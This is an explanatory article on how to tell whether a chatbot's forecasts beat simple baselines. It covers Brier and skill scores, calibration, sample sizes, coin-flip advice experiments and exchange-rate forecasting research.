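# Detecting when AI advice has no predictive value and should be ignored

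## What it means for advice to have no predictive value

A person who owns a few shares in a company asks a chatbot whether the price will be higher in a month. The chatbot replies that a modest rise looks more likely than a fall, because earnings have grown, a new product comes out in the autumn, and most analysts recommend the share. All of those facts may be correct and the reply may still be useless for the question, because other traders know the same facts. *Universal Laws and Economic Phenomena* (Gerig, 2010) explains that traders who foresee a rise buy at once and so remove it.

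Advice has predictive value if it makes a forecast more accurate than a simple baseline the user could have had without it. Advice with no predictive value leaves accuracy unchanged or reduces it. Nobody can tell from the wording alone whether a reply has predictive value, because a language model, the kind of AI system behind a chatbot, can write a good argument that a share will rise or fall without knowing anything about next month's price. It learns to write from an enormous amount of existing text, which includes many well-argued cases for both outcomes.

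A confident tone also says little about whether advice has predictive value. *Reliable and Responsible Foundation Models* (Yang, Han and colleagues, 2026), a survey of research published up to May 2025, describes evidence that the confidence models express in words imitates the phrasing of their training text and does not track how uncertain the answer is. Most of those studies used trivia questions with one short right answer, and the models are older than today's, so the finding may not fully apply to current advice. But stated confidence may be even less informative for forecasts, because the training text contains answers to trivia questions but not next month's share price.

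The tools for checking forecasts come largely from meteorology, where forecasters learn the outcome the next day and have debated how to score forecasts since the nineteenth century.

### Baselines, Brier scores and skill scores

A baseline is the simple forecast that advice has to beat. The WWRP/WGNE Joint Working Group on Forecast Verification Research, a group of meteorologists connected with the World Meteorological Organization, lists random chance, no change from the latest observation, and the long-run average as the usual baselines in its field. For the share, the no-change forecast is today's price, and the long-run average is the fraction of past months in which the price rose.

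An accuracy figure means very little without a baseline. The working group's guide gives an invented example in which a rain forecaster is right on 304 days out of 365, or 83%. It rained on 105 days that year, so someone who said "no rain" every morning would have been right on the other 260, or 71%. The forecaster improved on that by 12 points. *Exploring limits to prediction in complex social systems* (Martin, Hofman and colleagues, 2016) describes the same problem in research on social media. One team had reported "high accuracy" in predicting which tweets would pass a given number of retweets, but a naive baseline also did extremely well on that task.

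Counting right and wrong calls also throws away the forecaster's confidence. The Brier score keeps it. Glenn Brier of the US Weather Bureau proposed the score in 1950, and in the form now common for yes-or-no events it is the average squared gap between the stated probability and the outcome:

Brier score = (1/N) × Σ (pᵢ − oᵢ)²

Here N is the number of forecasts, pᵢ is the probability given to event i, and oᵢ is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. A lower score is better. Suppose the chatbot gives an 80% chance of a rise in each of ten months, and the share rises in six of them. Each rise contributes (0.8 − 1)² = 0.04 and each fall contributes (0.8 − 0)² = 0.64, for an average of 0.28. A user who said 50% every month would have scored 0.25. The chatbot did worse, even though it called the direction correctly in six months, because its 80% forecasts were far too confident for a share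 that rose only 60% of the time.

The skill score turns that comparison into a single number, the share of the baseline's error that the forecast removes:

Skill score = 1 − (Brier score of the forecast ÷ Brier score of the baseline)

A perfect forecaster gets 1, one who only matches the baseline gets 0, and one who does worse than the baseline gets a negative score. The chatbot gets 1 − 0.28/0.25 = −0.12. If the user had known beforehand that this share rises in about 60% of months, the fair baseline would be a constant forecast of 60%, which scores 0.24, and the chatbot's skill would fall to −0.17.

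The ten rain forecasts in Brier (1950), *Verification of Forecasts Expressed in Terms of Probability*, show real skill. They scored 0.19, where lower is better, against 0.42 for a constant forecast of 30%, the frequency with which it actually rained. (Brier counted rain and no-rain separately, which doubles every score but doesn't change the ratio.) The skill score is 0.55. Brier advised a forecaster with no skill to state the long-run frequency, and wrote that anyone who hoped to do better by forecasting only zeros and ones was "fooling nobody but himself". When the Weather Bureau tried the score on its own six-hour rain forecasts, some of the early criticism came, in Brier's view, from forecasters who were disillusioned to find how seldom they could predict rain with any confidence.

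Both numbers vary widely when there are few forecasts, and ten is very few. Brier scores can also look good simply because an event is rare. If a market crash comes in one month out of a hundred, saying "1%" every month gives a Brier score of about 0.01. That looks excellent, but the forecasts show no ability to predict when a crash will come, and their skill score against the base rate is zero.

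For quantities such as a price or an income, researchers usually report R-squared, the share of the variation in outcomes that a model accounts for. It is a skill score whose baseline is always predicting the average outcome. Martin and colleagues treat an R-squared of zero as no predictive value.

### Unpredictable outcomes, poor advisers and redundant advice

A skill score near zero can come about in quite different ways, and they call for different responses.

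The outcome may be unpredictable. No adviser can do better than 50% on a fair coin, and the user who understands this stops asking.

An outcome may also be predictable, but not by this adviser. Astronomers can use a comet's orbit to predict when it will return. A chatbot that guesses the date without knowing the orbit may be far off, so it makes sense to consult someone who knows it.

Advice can also be accurate but tell the user nothing new. Meteorologists give the example of a forecast of clear skies over the Sahara in the dry season, which is nearly always right but which nobody there needs. Whether a forecast is redundant depends on who hears it, because a traveller who knew nothing about deserts would learn something from this one. Similarly, a chatbot that repeats the probability implied by current market prices may be giving the best forecast available, but a user who has already looked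 at the prices learns nothing from it.

Redundant advice is fairly easy to spot because the user can write down a forecast before asking and see whether the answer improves on it. It is much harder to tell whether advice fails because the outcome is unpredictable or because the adviser is poor. Martin and colleagues note that failed predictions of a die roll and of a comet can look alike, although more effort will eventually correct only the comet forecasts. They tried to predict how many times people would pass on a post on Twitter, and even with unusually rich data, their best model accounted for less than half of the variation. They then simulated the spread of posts on an artificial network, where they could give the forecaster perfect knowledge of the system. This made much better prediction possible, but the achievable accuracy fell sharply once they introduced small errors about the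 quality of each post. They concluded that their Twitter result was probably close to the practical limit, which is a reasonable inference if the artificial network resembles the real one.

### Irreducible and reducible uncertainty

Statisticians describe the difference between the die and the comet in terms of two kinds of uncertainty. Irreducible, or aleatoric, uncertainty would remain even with all the information obtainable at the time of the forecast. Reducible, or epistemic, uncertainty comes from missing knowledge. Hüllermeier and Waegeman (2019), in *Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty in Machine Learning*, illustrate the difference with two questions: whether a coin will land heads or tails, and whether the Swahili word *kichwa* means head or tail. A person who speaks no Swahili might put 50% on each answer to both. Looking up *kichwa* in a dictionary would remove the uncertainty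 about its meaning, which is "head", but no book would remove the uncertainty about the coin toss.

The line is less firm than the example suggests. Hüllermeier and Waegeman ask what "reducible" means, since an outcome that looks random given one set of measurements may become predictable once another is added. Young (2026), in *Epistemic Uncertainty Is Not the Reducible Kind*, gives a proof based on a hidden switch that is equally likely to be up or down. All the past data come from one room, where every result is a fair coin toss whatever the position of the switch. The task is to predict the result in a second room, where it equals the switch's position. Another million observations from the first room would not reduce the uncertainty, but one observation from the second would remove it completely. Young therefore divides reducible uncertainty into a part that more of the same data would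 remove and a part that only a different source of data would remove. This matters for AI advice because a model can take in ever more text about companies without getting closer to a fact that the text does not contain.

Yan and Rahal (2024) argue in *On the Unknowable Limits to Prediction* that nobody can know when only irreducible uncertainty is left, because an outcome is always unpredictable from some particular information, and better measurements or models may turn up. They add that the amount of remaining randomness depends on how the question is phrased. For example, it is easier to predict how a person will vote at the next election than three elections from now. *Predictability of Complex Systems* (2025), a review of methods for estimating the limits of prediction, is more optimistic and treats an estimated ceiling as a benchmark for how much a forecasting method can still improve.

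Both positions have some merit. The ceiling on predictive accuracy follows from arithmetic for a fair coin or a simulation whose rules the researcher wrote, but for a share price or a human life it depends on assumptions that might be wrong. A person deciding whether to act on a chatbot's answer can mostly ignore the dispute, because they need to know whether this chatbot, with the information it has today, beats the baseline, while researchers can investigate whether a future adviser could.

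### Calibration and discrimination

Developers and researchers often describe forecasters as well calibrated, which may be true even of a forecaster with no predictive value. Calibration means that stated probabilities match frequencies, so about 70% of the events given a 70% chance happen. Discrimination is the ability to give higher probabilities to events that happen than to events that don't. An adviser who gives heads a 50% chance before every flip of a fair coin has perfect calibration but no discrimination.

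Nobody could do better with the coin, but *Calibeating* (Foster and Hart, 2022) gives an example where somebody could. It rains on every odd day and stays dry on every even day. One forecaster says 100% on odd days and 0% on even days, and another says 50% every day. Both are calibrated, the second because it rains on exactly half of all days. The first has a Brier score of 0 and the second has a score of 0.25.

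Foster and Hart explain the gap by splitting the Brier score into two parts, calibration and refinement. Calibration measures how far each stated probability is from the frequency of rain on the days that received it. Refinement measures how mixed the outcomes were among days that received the same forecast. The forecaster who always says 50% gives wet and dry days the same forecast, so the refinement score is 0.25 and the calibration score is 0. A third forecaster, who says 75% on odd days and 25% on even days, is poorly calibrated, because it always rains after "75%" and never after "25%". That forecaster's Brier score is only 0.0625, all of it from calibration, and anyone who notices the pattern can use the forecasts to tell exactly which days will be wet.

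A user can repair bad calibration. If it has rained on 40% of the days when an adviser said 70%, the user should read the next "70%" as 40%. Foster and Hart prove that a version of this correction, using only past days, works in the long run whatever the weather. Relabelling cannot repair a lack of discrimination, because the forecasts contain no information about which days differ. Calibration also requires no expertise. Foster and Rakesh Vohra showed in 1998 that a randomised procedure can produce calibrated forecasts of any sequence of events without using any information about what generates it. *Calibeating Made Simple* (2026) concludes that calibration by itself cannot separate real experts from uninformative procedures.

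Still, calibration is useful. If a user feels sure that a coin is due for heads, a calibrated forecast of 50% brings them back to the baseline. But the user should not take a good calibration record as evidence that the adviser can distinguish one month from another.

### When advice is worth following

Accuracy matters to a user only through decisions. Amin, Bennouna and colleagues (2026), in *A Bayesian Framework for Human–AI Collaboration*, start from the best that a person can do with no information, which means choosing the one action with the lowest expected loss and sticking to it. The value of a piece of information is the amount by which the best possible use of it would lower that loss. For someone who already knows a few things, the relevant quantity is the marginal value of the AI's advice:

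marginal value = value of (own knowledge + advice) − value of own knowledge

This quantity can never be negative, because an ideal user can always ignore the advice and do what seemed best before. Real users do worse than the ideal user, and Amin and colleagues write their actual benefit as the marginal value minus a penalty for misusing the advice. When the advice contains no information, the marginal value is zero and only the penalty can remain. One source of the penalty is double counting. The shareholder has read about the strong earnings, hears about them again from the chatbot, takes this as independent confirmation, and buys more. In some versions of the model, this mistake does enough harm that even informative advice makes decisions worse.

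People also underuse good advice. *Explaining and Improving Information Complementarities in Multi-Agent Decision-making (2025)* analyses an experiment on spotting manipulated videos in which the AI's predictions held about 65% of all the information value available for the task. The decisions of unaided people held about 15%, and those of people who could see the AI's predictions held only about 30%. Distrusting all advice therefore does not solve the problem, because although ignoring empty advice does no harm, ignoring good advice can lead to much worse decisions.

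A simple bet shows where the boundary lies. Suppose a bet on whether a share will rise or fall wins or loses £50, and placing it costs £5 in fees. A user who follows an adviser with hit rate p wins £50 with probability p and loses £50 with probability 1 − p, so the expected profit per bet is

(2p − 1) × £50 − £5

At a hit rate of 50%, the user loses an average of £5 per bet, which is the fee. At 60%, the user gains an average of £5. The break-even point is 55%, so an adviser who is right 53% of the time has predictive value in the statistical sense, but following the advice still loses money. The baseline decision, not betting, earns zero.

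An adviser who is right only 30% of the time would be worth more than one who is right 60% of the time, provided the user knew the hit rate, because betting against the first adviser earns £15 on average. Discrimination, the ability to tell better calls from worse ones, also makes advice more valuable. Suppose an adviser is right 65% of the time on one call in five and 50% of the time on the rest, for an overall hit rate of 53%. A user who follows every call loses an average of £2 per bet, but if the adviser marks the better calls in advance, a user who bets only on those earns an average of £10 per bet.

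### How long it takes to find out

All of this assumes that the user knows the hit rate. In practice the user has to estimate it from a string of hits and misses. NIST's *Sample sizes required*, part of the US standards institute's statistics handbook, gives the formula for how many trials it takes to tell one proportion from another. The table applies this formula with the usual settings. A worthless adviser has a 5% chance of looking better or worse than a coin flip, and an adviser with the stated hit rate has an 80% chance of being distinguished from one.

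| True hit rate | Expected profit per bet | Calls needed to tell it from 50% | Time at one call a week |
|---|---|---|---|
| 52% | −£3 | 4,904 | 94 years |
| 55% | £0 | 783 | 15 years |
| 60% | £5 | 194 | under 4 years |

The middle row matters most because following the advice breaks even at 55%. The handbook recommends a small correction that raises 783 to 803. A user who tested a worthless adviser with real bets for those 15 years would expect to pay about £3,900 in fees.

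The calls also have to be independent. Weekly answers to "will it be higher in a month?" are not, because consecutive forecast periods share most of their days. At one separate call a month, 783 calls take 65 years. Asking about ten shares at once helps, but it gives fewer than ten independent calls because shares tend to rise and fall together.

Over the periods that people experience, luck can easily hide whether an adviser has any skill. After a year of weekly calls, about one worthless adviser in four will have been right at least 55% of the time, while more than a quarter of advisers with a true hit rate of 55% will have been right on half their calls or fewer. A user who tries several advisers and keeps the one with the best record is even more likely to have kept one who was lucky. Experience alone therefore seldom exposes worthless advice, and a user can follow an adviser for years,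 remembering some hits and some misses, without having grounds for a conclusion either way.

Researchers can test a model faster by asking it hundreds of separate questions at once, and they learn more from stated probabilities than from hits and misses alone. The quickest method is to replay past questions whose answers are already known. Look-ahead bias inflates the results of a replay when the forecaster or its training data already contained information from after the forecast date. *Detecting Lookahead Bias in LLM Forecasts* (2025) gives the example of Kodak's share price, whose jump in July 2020 a model may "predict" because it learned from articles that reported it. Researchers can avoid this bias by using events later than the training data, or models with strict cut-off dates, such as the twelve that Yan, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *DatedGPT*, trained on text ending in successive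 years from 2013 to 2024.

### What it means to ignore advice

Ignoring a forecast means making the baseline decision, the one the user would have made without it. In the betting example, the user places no bet. The shareholder probably does nothing, or sells for a reason unrelated to next month's price, such as needing the money.

Sometimes people have to make a decision even without a useful forecast. A couple planning a July wedding must decide whether to hire a marquee, and if a chatbot's forecast for that Saturday is worthless, they can still go by how often it rains in July. Other parts of the reply may still be correct and can be checked, such as what marquees cost or, in the answer about the share, the fees and how far such share prices usually move in a month.

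Ignoring worthless advice is better than partly adjusting toward it. For an event that is as uncertain as a coin toss, the expected Brier score of a forecast q is 0.25 + (q − 0.5)², so a user who accepts a baseless forecast of 80% can expect to score 0.34. Averaging that forecast with 50% gives 65% and an expected score of 0.2725, which removes three-quarters of the added error, while returning to 50% removes all of it.

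## Paying for predictions of coin flips

A forecast of a fair coin flip has no predictive value, so nobody should pay for one. Someone who buys a worthless share tip may overestimate how predictable share prices are, but almost everyone knows that coin flips are random. Researchers can therefore use coin flips to test whether people ignore advice that they should know is worthless.

Powdthavee and Riyanto (2014), in *Would you pay for transparently useless advice?*, ran such a test with 378 university students in Thailand and Singapore. Each student sat at a table with five numbered envelopes taped to it, each containing a prediction of heads or tails for one of five upcoming coin flips. The students supplied the coins, and a new student volunteer flipped the coin in front of everyone in each round. The coin changed after the second and fourth flips. The experimenters said nothing about who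 had made the predictions or how.

Students started with 100 tokens in Thailand or 300 in Singapore. In each round, a student could pay 10 tokens, equivalent to 20 Singapore cents, to open that round's envelope before betting. Everyone then bet at least 10 tokens on heads or tails, and the volunteer flipped the coin. A correct bet returned double the stake, and a wrong one lost it. Students who had not paid could then open the envelope for free to see whether the prediction had been right.

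Before seeing any results, 55 students (14.5%) bought the first prediction. Powdthavee and Riyanto analysed them separately, because they may have believed in the predictions from the start, and focused on the 323 who had declined. Of those who had seen only correct predictions, about 9% bought the next prediction after seeing one, 17% after two, 31% after three and 45% after four. The last figure is 10 students out of 22 (the paper's text gives it as 43%). Only 1% to 4% of students who had seen a mix of right and wrong predictions bought the next. After four wrong predictions in a row, 17% bought, perhaps because a prediction that is always wrong would be as useful as one that is always right.

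A perfect record raised students' chance of buying a prediction by 15 percentage points after two correct predictions, 21 after three and 27 after four, compared with a mixed record. These estimates are adjusted for gender, country, test scores and betting history, and the estimate after four has a margin of error of about 20 points either way. The 323 students bought predictions on only 88 of their 1,292 later opportunities.

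Buyers bet in line with the prediction in the envelope on 70 of those 88 occasions. In the last three rounds, they also staked about 31% to 67% more than non-buyers (converted from the paper's logarithmic estimates), although the smallest of these differences could be due to chance. The bets paid even money, so a larger stake increased the risk without changing the average winnings. The average loss from following the advice was therefore just the fee, but it would be larger in a market where costs grow with the size of the trade.

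The students took a paid test of probability and statistics, and Powdthavee and Riyanto found no significant difference between high and low scorers in how strongly a streak of correct predictions affected buying. Few students saw long streaks, so a modest protective effect of statistical ability could have gone unnoticed, but a repeat with 750 students also found no relationship between test scores and buying.

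### How to guarantee a perfect record

The experimenters had no way to predict the coins. They produced the streaks by giving different students different predictions.

Suppose 32 people each get a set of envelopes predicting five coin flips, and each set contains a different one of the 32 possible sequences of heads and tails. Whether the first coin lands heads or tails, 16 people see a correct prediction. Eight of them see a second, four a third, two a fourth, and one person sees five correct predictions in a row. The probability that a particular person chosen in advance sees all five is 1 in 32, or about 3%, but someone is certain to. In the actual experiment, 191 of the 378 students saw a correct first prediction, 92 saw two in a row, 48 saw three and 23 saw four. The British magician Derren Brown had used the same method on television in 2008 to convince one person that he could predict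 six horse races.

*When Transparency Fails* (Powdthavee, Riyanto and Zhang, 2024) describes a fraudster on Instagram, a self-styled currency "guru", who told some followers that a currency would rise and others that it would fall, then publicised only the correct forecasts. Thousands of people, mostly young adults, invested based on these tips, and many lost substantial sums.

A chatbot can produce perfect records without anyone intending it. If a million people each asked a chatbot to predict five flips of their own coin, about 31,000 would see five correct answers. Other people would be more likely to hear about these results than the rest, because they make better stories.

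### How far five correct calls should change a belief

A streak of correct calls is some evidence that a source can predict, but usually very weak evidence. Suppose a student thinks there is a 1 in 10,000 chance that the envelopes are infallible, through some trick, and that otherwise they are right half the time. An infallible source is certain to get five calls right, and a guessing source does so 1 time in 32. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a probability on new evidence, gives

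P(infallible after five hits) = 0.0001 ÷ (0.0001 + 0.9999 × 1/32) ≈ 0.0032

The student's belief in a trick rises from 0.01% to about 0.3%, so the student should expect the next call to be right about 50.2% of the time. Each further hit roughly doubles that small probability, and it would take 14 hits in a row in total before the student should think that a trick is more likely than luck.

The students had seen at most four hits when they decided whether to buy a prediction, and after four hits the same calculation gives a 0.16% chance of a trick. On a bet of 50 tokens, a 0.16% chance of an infallible prediction is worth less than a tenth of a token, and the envelope cost 10. To break even, a student would have to believe there was a 20% chance of a trick. Four hits would raise a student's suspicion to that level if it had started at about 1 in 65.

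Students in a laboratory could plausibly suspect a trick, as Powdthavee and Riyanto acknowledge. A student might wonder why the envelopes were there if they were useless, and conclude after a few correct predictions that the experimenters were hiding something. Powdthavee and Riyanto could not rule this out. When they asked the Singapore students for their reasons, buyers who had seen four correct predictions mostly cited that past success and did not mention trickery, but someone who suspected a trick could give the same reason. Powdthavee and Riyanto have a better reply to the suggestion that students bought to please the experimenters, because in that case students who had seen a mix of right and wrong predictions should have bought about as often as those who had seen only correct ones.

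The calculation also assumes that the student would have seen the record however it turned out. If a promoter looks through many records and shows only the best, a perfect record would appear whether or not anyone had skill, so it should not change the student's belief. Anyone who sees an advertised record therefore needs to know how many others the promoter left out.

### Why people expect some streaks to end and others to continue

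The gambler's fallacy is the belief that a random sequence tends to reverse, so that tails is "due" after several heads. The hot-hand fallacy is the belief that a streak will continue even though nothing makes that likely. The students showed signs of both. After two heads, they were 31 percentage points less likely to bet on heads than students who had seen one head and one tail. When the predictions in the envelopes had been right several times, many students expected the next one to be right too.

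A belief in streaks is not always a fallacy. Several studies of the "hot hand" in basketball concluded that players were no more likely to score after a run of successful shots. Miller and Sanjurjo (2015), in *Surprised by the Gambler's and Hot Hand Fallacies?*, proved that a standard way of measuring such streaks is biased. For example, a fair coin flipped three times can produce six sequences with a head before the last flip. If the share of heads among the flips that follow a head is calculated for each sequence, the average of those shares is 5/12, or about 42%, instead of 50%. A player who scores at the same rate after hits as after misses may therefore have a hot hand that the measure hides. This reopens the question for basketball but gives no reason to think that a fair coin is more likely to repeat its last result.

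Rabin and Vayanos (2010), in *The Gambler's and Hot-Hand Fallacies*, argue that the first fallacy can cause the second. Their main example is an investor watching a fund whose return each year is the managers' ability plus luck. Luck in one year is independent of luck in the next, but the investor believes that it reverses. If the same managers stay for good, the model writes this belief as

luck this year = fresh chance − α × (luck last year + δ × luck two years ago + δ² × luck three years ago + …)

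The number α sets how strongly the investor expects a reversal, and δ sets how slowly older results lose their influence. Rabin and Vayanos estimate an α of about 0.2 and a δ of about 0.7 from an earlier experiment in which people made up sequences that looked random to them. After three heads, participants wrote a fourth only about 30% of the time.

Suppose that managers come and go. After a good year or two, the investor expects the luck to turn. If the good years continue, the investor thinks that luck alone would have run out by now, decides that better managers must have joined, and expects the good results to last. So the model predicts that people bet on reversal after short streaks and on continuation after long ones.

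This works only if people are unsure how the results come about. When they know a sequence is random, the model predicts that they will expect reversals after streaks of any length, and more strongly after longer ones. A student who knew the envelopes were guesses should therefore have thought another correct prediction less likely after several in a row, and bet against any prediction they bought. Instead, students paid for the predictions and followed them.

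The students could be sure the coin was fair and still be unsure whether the predictions in the envelopes were worthless, because nobody had told them how the predictions were made. Powdthavee and Riyanto correctly answer that no method can predict a fair coin, but a student who suspected a trick would not have accepted that. In a better test, the experimenters would tell the students exactly how they had made the predictions.

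### Telling people how the predictions were made

Powdthavee and colleagues did this in 2024 with 750 students in Singapore. They randomly assigned the students to four groups. One repeated the original experiment. Another saw a diagram of the splitting method before the first bet. In the other two groups, students obtained a prediction by donating the 10 tokens to the charity CARE International, and one of these groups also saw the diagram. The table shows the share who paid or donated for the next prediction when every earlier one had been right.

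| Correct calls so far | Pay, no explanation | Pay, method explained | Donate, no explanation | Donate, method explained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 16% of 94 | 10% of 99 | 29% of 80 | 20% of 90 |
| 2 | 22% of 45 | 22% of 50 | 40% of 40 | 28% of 43 |
| 3 | 27% of 22 | 12% of 25 | 68% of 19 | 32% of 19 |
| 4 | 36% of 11 | 17% of 12 | 90% of 10 | 45% of 11 |

In the group that received no explanation, demand again rose as the streak grew. Powdthavee and colleagues conclude that explaining the method reduced demand for paid predictions and that presenting the payment as a donation undid much of this reduction.

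The evidence for the first conclusion is weaker than it seems. The explanation made no difference after two correct calls, and after four, 4 of 11 students bought a prediction without the explanation and 2 of 12 with it. None of the tests of whether the explanation weakened the effect of a streak was statistically significant. Across all rows, students paid 20% of the time without the explanation and 14% with it, a modest drop in the expected direction.

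The explanation also seems to have reduced donations, from 41% to 25% of occasions. This fall was larger in percentage points than the fall in payments, but it started from a much higher level. Donors who received the explanation still took predictions more often than paying participants who did not receive it.

People may value donating to charity for its own sake, so a donation does not prove that someone believed in the prediction. Powdthavee and colleagues suggest that some students hoped a good deed would keep their luck going. They also consider whether a run of correct predictions simply put students in a generous mood, but argue that this would not explain why those who paid or donated also tended to bet on the predicted outcome and to stake more.

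These results contradict Rabin and Vayanos more directly. Students who had seen the diagram knew that both the coins and the predictions were random. Even so, after two correct predictions they were about 19 percentage points more likely to pay than students in the original version who had seen mixed records. The coin bets also departed from the theory. After two heads, students tended to bet on tails, as expected, but after four heads they were about 14 points more likely to bet on heads. Only 74 students saw four heads, and everyone in a session watched the same coin, so this second result depends on a few sessions.

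Explaining how a forecast was made is still a sensible remedy, since it takes little effort and addresses a suspicion that the record alone leaves open. Explaining will be harder outside the laboratory. A diagram can show the whole splitting method, but Powdthavee and colleagues accept that real forecasts of prices or sports results are more difficult to explain.

### The same record from an AI, a person or dice

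In *Hot Hands or Cold Bots?*, Herold, Lambrecht and Wengström (2025) tested whether the source of predictions matters, such as whether they come from a person or an AI. The coin experiments did not compare sources. The researchers recruited 900 people online and analysed 810, after removing the fastest and slowest. Everyone saw the same 24 records of eight outcomes, each a success or a failure, and decided after each record whether to count on the next outcome being a success. One group learned that the records came from AI models predicting whether a share would rise or fall, another that they came from people doing the same task, and a third that they came from dice rolls, where a success meant beating a fixed but unknown number.

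Herold and colleagues measured how much a good record mattered by comparing each mostly successful record with the same record with successes and failures swapped. A score of 1 means that a person always counted on success after the good record and never after the bad one, and a score of 0 means that the record made no difference. The average was 0.608 for human forecasters, 0.560 for AI and 0.296 for dice. A direct comparison of these scores found no significant difference between AI and humans, but a more detailed regression found a somewhat weaker reaction to AI.

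They also compared records with the same number of successes in the opposite order. When the successes came late, people in the dice group became less likely to count on another one (an average change of −0.136), consistent with the gambler's fallacy. The change was close to zero for AI and human forecasters. So people treated the AI's record much more like a person's than like a series of dice rolls.

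People seem to have reacted least to the dice records, which were the most informative. If six of eight rolls beat an unknown number, that number is probably low and the next roll will probably beat it too. The AI and human forecasters had seen only five days of prices for an unnamed share, so their successes were probably mostly luck. Herold and colleagues did not assess whether people's conclusions were correct.

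The study measures how people react to records, not how willing they are to follow worthless advice. Nobody had to pay for a forecast or choose between an AI's prediction and their own judgement. If a record contained no information, counting on another success was, on average, no worse than counting on a failure, so even a slight hunch was enough to decide the choice. A score of 0.560 therefore does not mean that people strongly trusted the AI.

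*Algorithm Credulity* (Chevrier, Corgnet and colleagues, 2024) comes closer to measuring that willingness. In its prediction task, people were more likely to follow the same faulty advice when it came from an algorithm than from a person, and this reduced their expected earnings by 13%.

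## Exchange-rate forecasts and the random walk

Since the early 1980s, economists have struggled to predict the major exchange rates more accurately than a forecast of no change, even though the rates depend on things economists understand fairly well, such as interest rates, inflation and trade. If a Canadian importer who owes US$100,000 in a month asks a chatbot whether to buy the dollars now or wait for a better rate, the chatbot can discuss all of these factors sensibly, but its prediction may still be no more accurate than that forecast.

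### Why competition removes predictable changes

Gerig gives the example of a share that sells for $90 when everyone knows it will sell for $100 in the next period. Nobody would accept $90 for it, and buyers would pay almost $100, so the price jumps immediately. After that, only new information can move it. The economist Paul Samuelson derived this result mathematically in 1965. The result implies that prices in a busy market should follow something close to a random walk, in which the best forecast of the next value is the present one.

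A price can have well-understood causes and still be nearly impossible to predict, because traders have already acted on what they know about those causes.

However, competition removes only the changes that traders could profit from. *Exchange Rates and Fundamentals* (Engel and West, 2004) points out that Samuelson's argument does not imply an exact random walk for currencies, because money held in a currency also earns interest. If US interest rates are two percentage points above Canadian ones, traders must expect the US dollar to fall by about 2% against the Canadian dollar over the year, or they would all move their money into US dollars. Traders can't profit from this predictable fall because it offsets the extra interest. The fall is only about 0.17% a month, while the standard deviation of monthly changes against the US dollar is between 2.4% and 3.6% for nine other major currencies,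 according to the data in *AI and Exchange Rate Predictability* (Izadyar, 2026).

Traders can also earn a predictable reward for bearing risk. In Izadyar's data, a portfolio that bought high-interest currencies and sold low-interest ones earned an average of 3.2% a year from 2001 to 2024, with occasional sharp losses. Many economists regard this return as compensation for the risk of those losses. A trader can earn this return over many years without knowing which way any currency will move next month.

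The size of movements is much easier to predict than their direction. Brini (2026), in *Forecasting Realized Volatility with Time Series Foundation Models*, reports correlations of 0.33 to 0.65 between one day's volatility and the next day's for five currency pairs. In Izadyar's data, the correlation between one month's exchange-rate change and the next month's lies between −0.07 and 0.03. Squaring these correlations shows that the previous value accounts for 11% to 43% of the variation in daily volatility, but less than 0.5% of the variation in monthly changes. The periods differ, but the contrast is large. A chatbot could give the importer a useful answer about how far the rate might move.

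### The models that could not beat "no change"

Meese and Rogoff (1983), in *Empirical Exchange Rate Models of the Seventies*, tested the leading economic models of the time on four exchange rates: the dollar against the German mark, the Japanese yen, the British pound, and an average of currencies weighted by trade. The three models were versions of one equation:

log exchange rate = a₀ + a₁ × (relative money supply) + a₂ × (relative income) + a₃ × (gap in short-term interest rates) + a₄ × (gap in expected inflation) + a₅ × (US trade balance) + a₆ × (foreign trade balance) + error

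The simplest model assumes that prices adjust immediately and leaves out inflation and trade balances. Another allows prices to adjust slowly and includes inflation. The fullest model adds trade balances.

Earlier researchers had judged such models by how well they fitted past data, and they fitted reasonably well. Meese and Rogoff instead made each model forecast data that it had not yet seen. They estimated the equations on monthly data from March 1973, made forecasts one, three, six and twelve months ahead from November 1976, added another month of data, and repeated the process until June 1981. Their main measure was the root mean square error:

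RMSE = √[(1/N) × Σ (forecast − actual)²]

The table shows the forecast errors from a version of the test that used price levels instead of money supplies. The errors are approximately percentages because the forecasts were of the logarithm of the exchange rate. The "best model" is whichever of the three had the smallest error for that exchange rate and horizon, and nobody could have known beforehand which one it would be.

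| Dollar against | No change, 1 month | Best model, 1 month | No change, 12 months | Best model, 12 months |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mark | 3.17% | 3.31% | 12.98% | 15.25% |
| Yen | 3.70% | 3.70% | 18.31% | 20.55% |
| Pound | 2.56% | 2.57% | 9.96% | 12.28% |
| Trade-weighted average | 1.99% | 2.18% | 8.65% | 9.45% |

With these errors, the best model's skill score for the mark at twelve months is 1 − 15.25²/12.98² = −0.38. No model consistently beat the random walk across currencies and horizons, though some variants did in individual cases. One model's twelve-month error for the yen against the mark was 16.0%, compared with 19.4% for the random walk.

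The result was striking because Meese and Rogoff gave the economic models information that no real forecaster could have. To forecast the exchange rate a year ahead, a model needs next year's money supply, income and interest rates, and Meese and Rogoff supplied the actual figures. Bad forecasts of these inputs therefore could not explain the models' poor performance.

The random walk, which predicts no change in the exchange rate, was the best forecast available, but it was not a good one. Its error for the yen was 18.3% after a year, and Meese and Rogoff wrote that it "does not predict well".

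### Why a correct theory can still fail to forecast

Economists first took these results as evidence against the models. Engel and West showed that a correct model could produce the same failure. They treat an exchange rate like the price of any other asset, which depends on what traders expect in the future:

exchange rate today = (1 − b) × (x today + b × expected x next quarter + b² × expected x in two quarters + …)

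Here x stands for the economic conditions that determine the exchange rate, such as relative money supplies, and b is a discount factor between 0 and 1. The closer b is to 1, the more the distant future matters. At b = 0.98, conditions a year or more ahead carry 92% of the total weight.

Suppose that x tends to keep moving in the same direction, so that each quarter's change is φ times the last one plus a surprise. The model then implies

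change in exchange rate = [φ(1 − b) ÷ (1 − bφ)] × last quarter's change in x + [1 ÷ (1 − bφ)] × this quarter's surprise

Only the part with last quarter's change is predictable. With φ = 0.5 and b = 0.5, it accounts for about 8% of the variation in the exchange rate. With b = 0.98, it accounts for about 0.01%, because traders have already included nearly all of the expected movement in today's rate. Engel and West take values of b between 0.97 and 0.98 from earlier studies of how demand for money responds to interest rates. They calculate that even with b = 0.9, a researcher would need more than 1,600 quarters (400 years) of data to detect the predictable part from the exchange rate's own past changes.

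This may also help explain why Meese and Rogoff's models improved so little when they were given the actual later values of their inputs. A forecaster who knows next year's money supply still does not know what traders will expect next year about the years that follow.

If exchange rates reflect traders' expectations, they should help predict the economy. Engel and West tested this with data from 1974 to 2001 for the United States and six other large economies. Exchange rates helped predict economic conditions in 12 of 36 tests at the 10% significance level, where chance would produce about four. Engel and West are cautious about this evidence and accept that unmeasured shocks could also make exchange rates look random.

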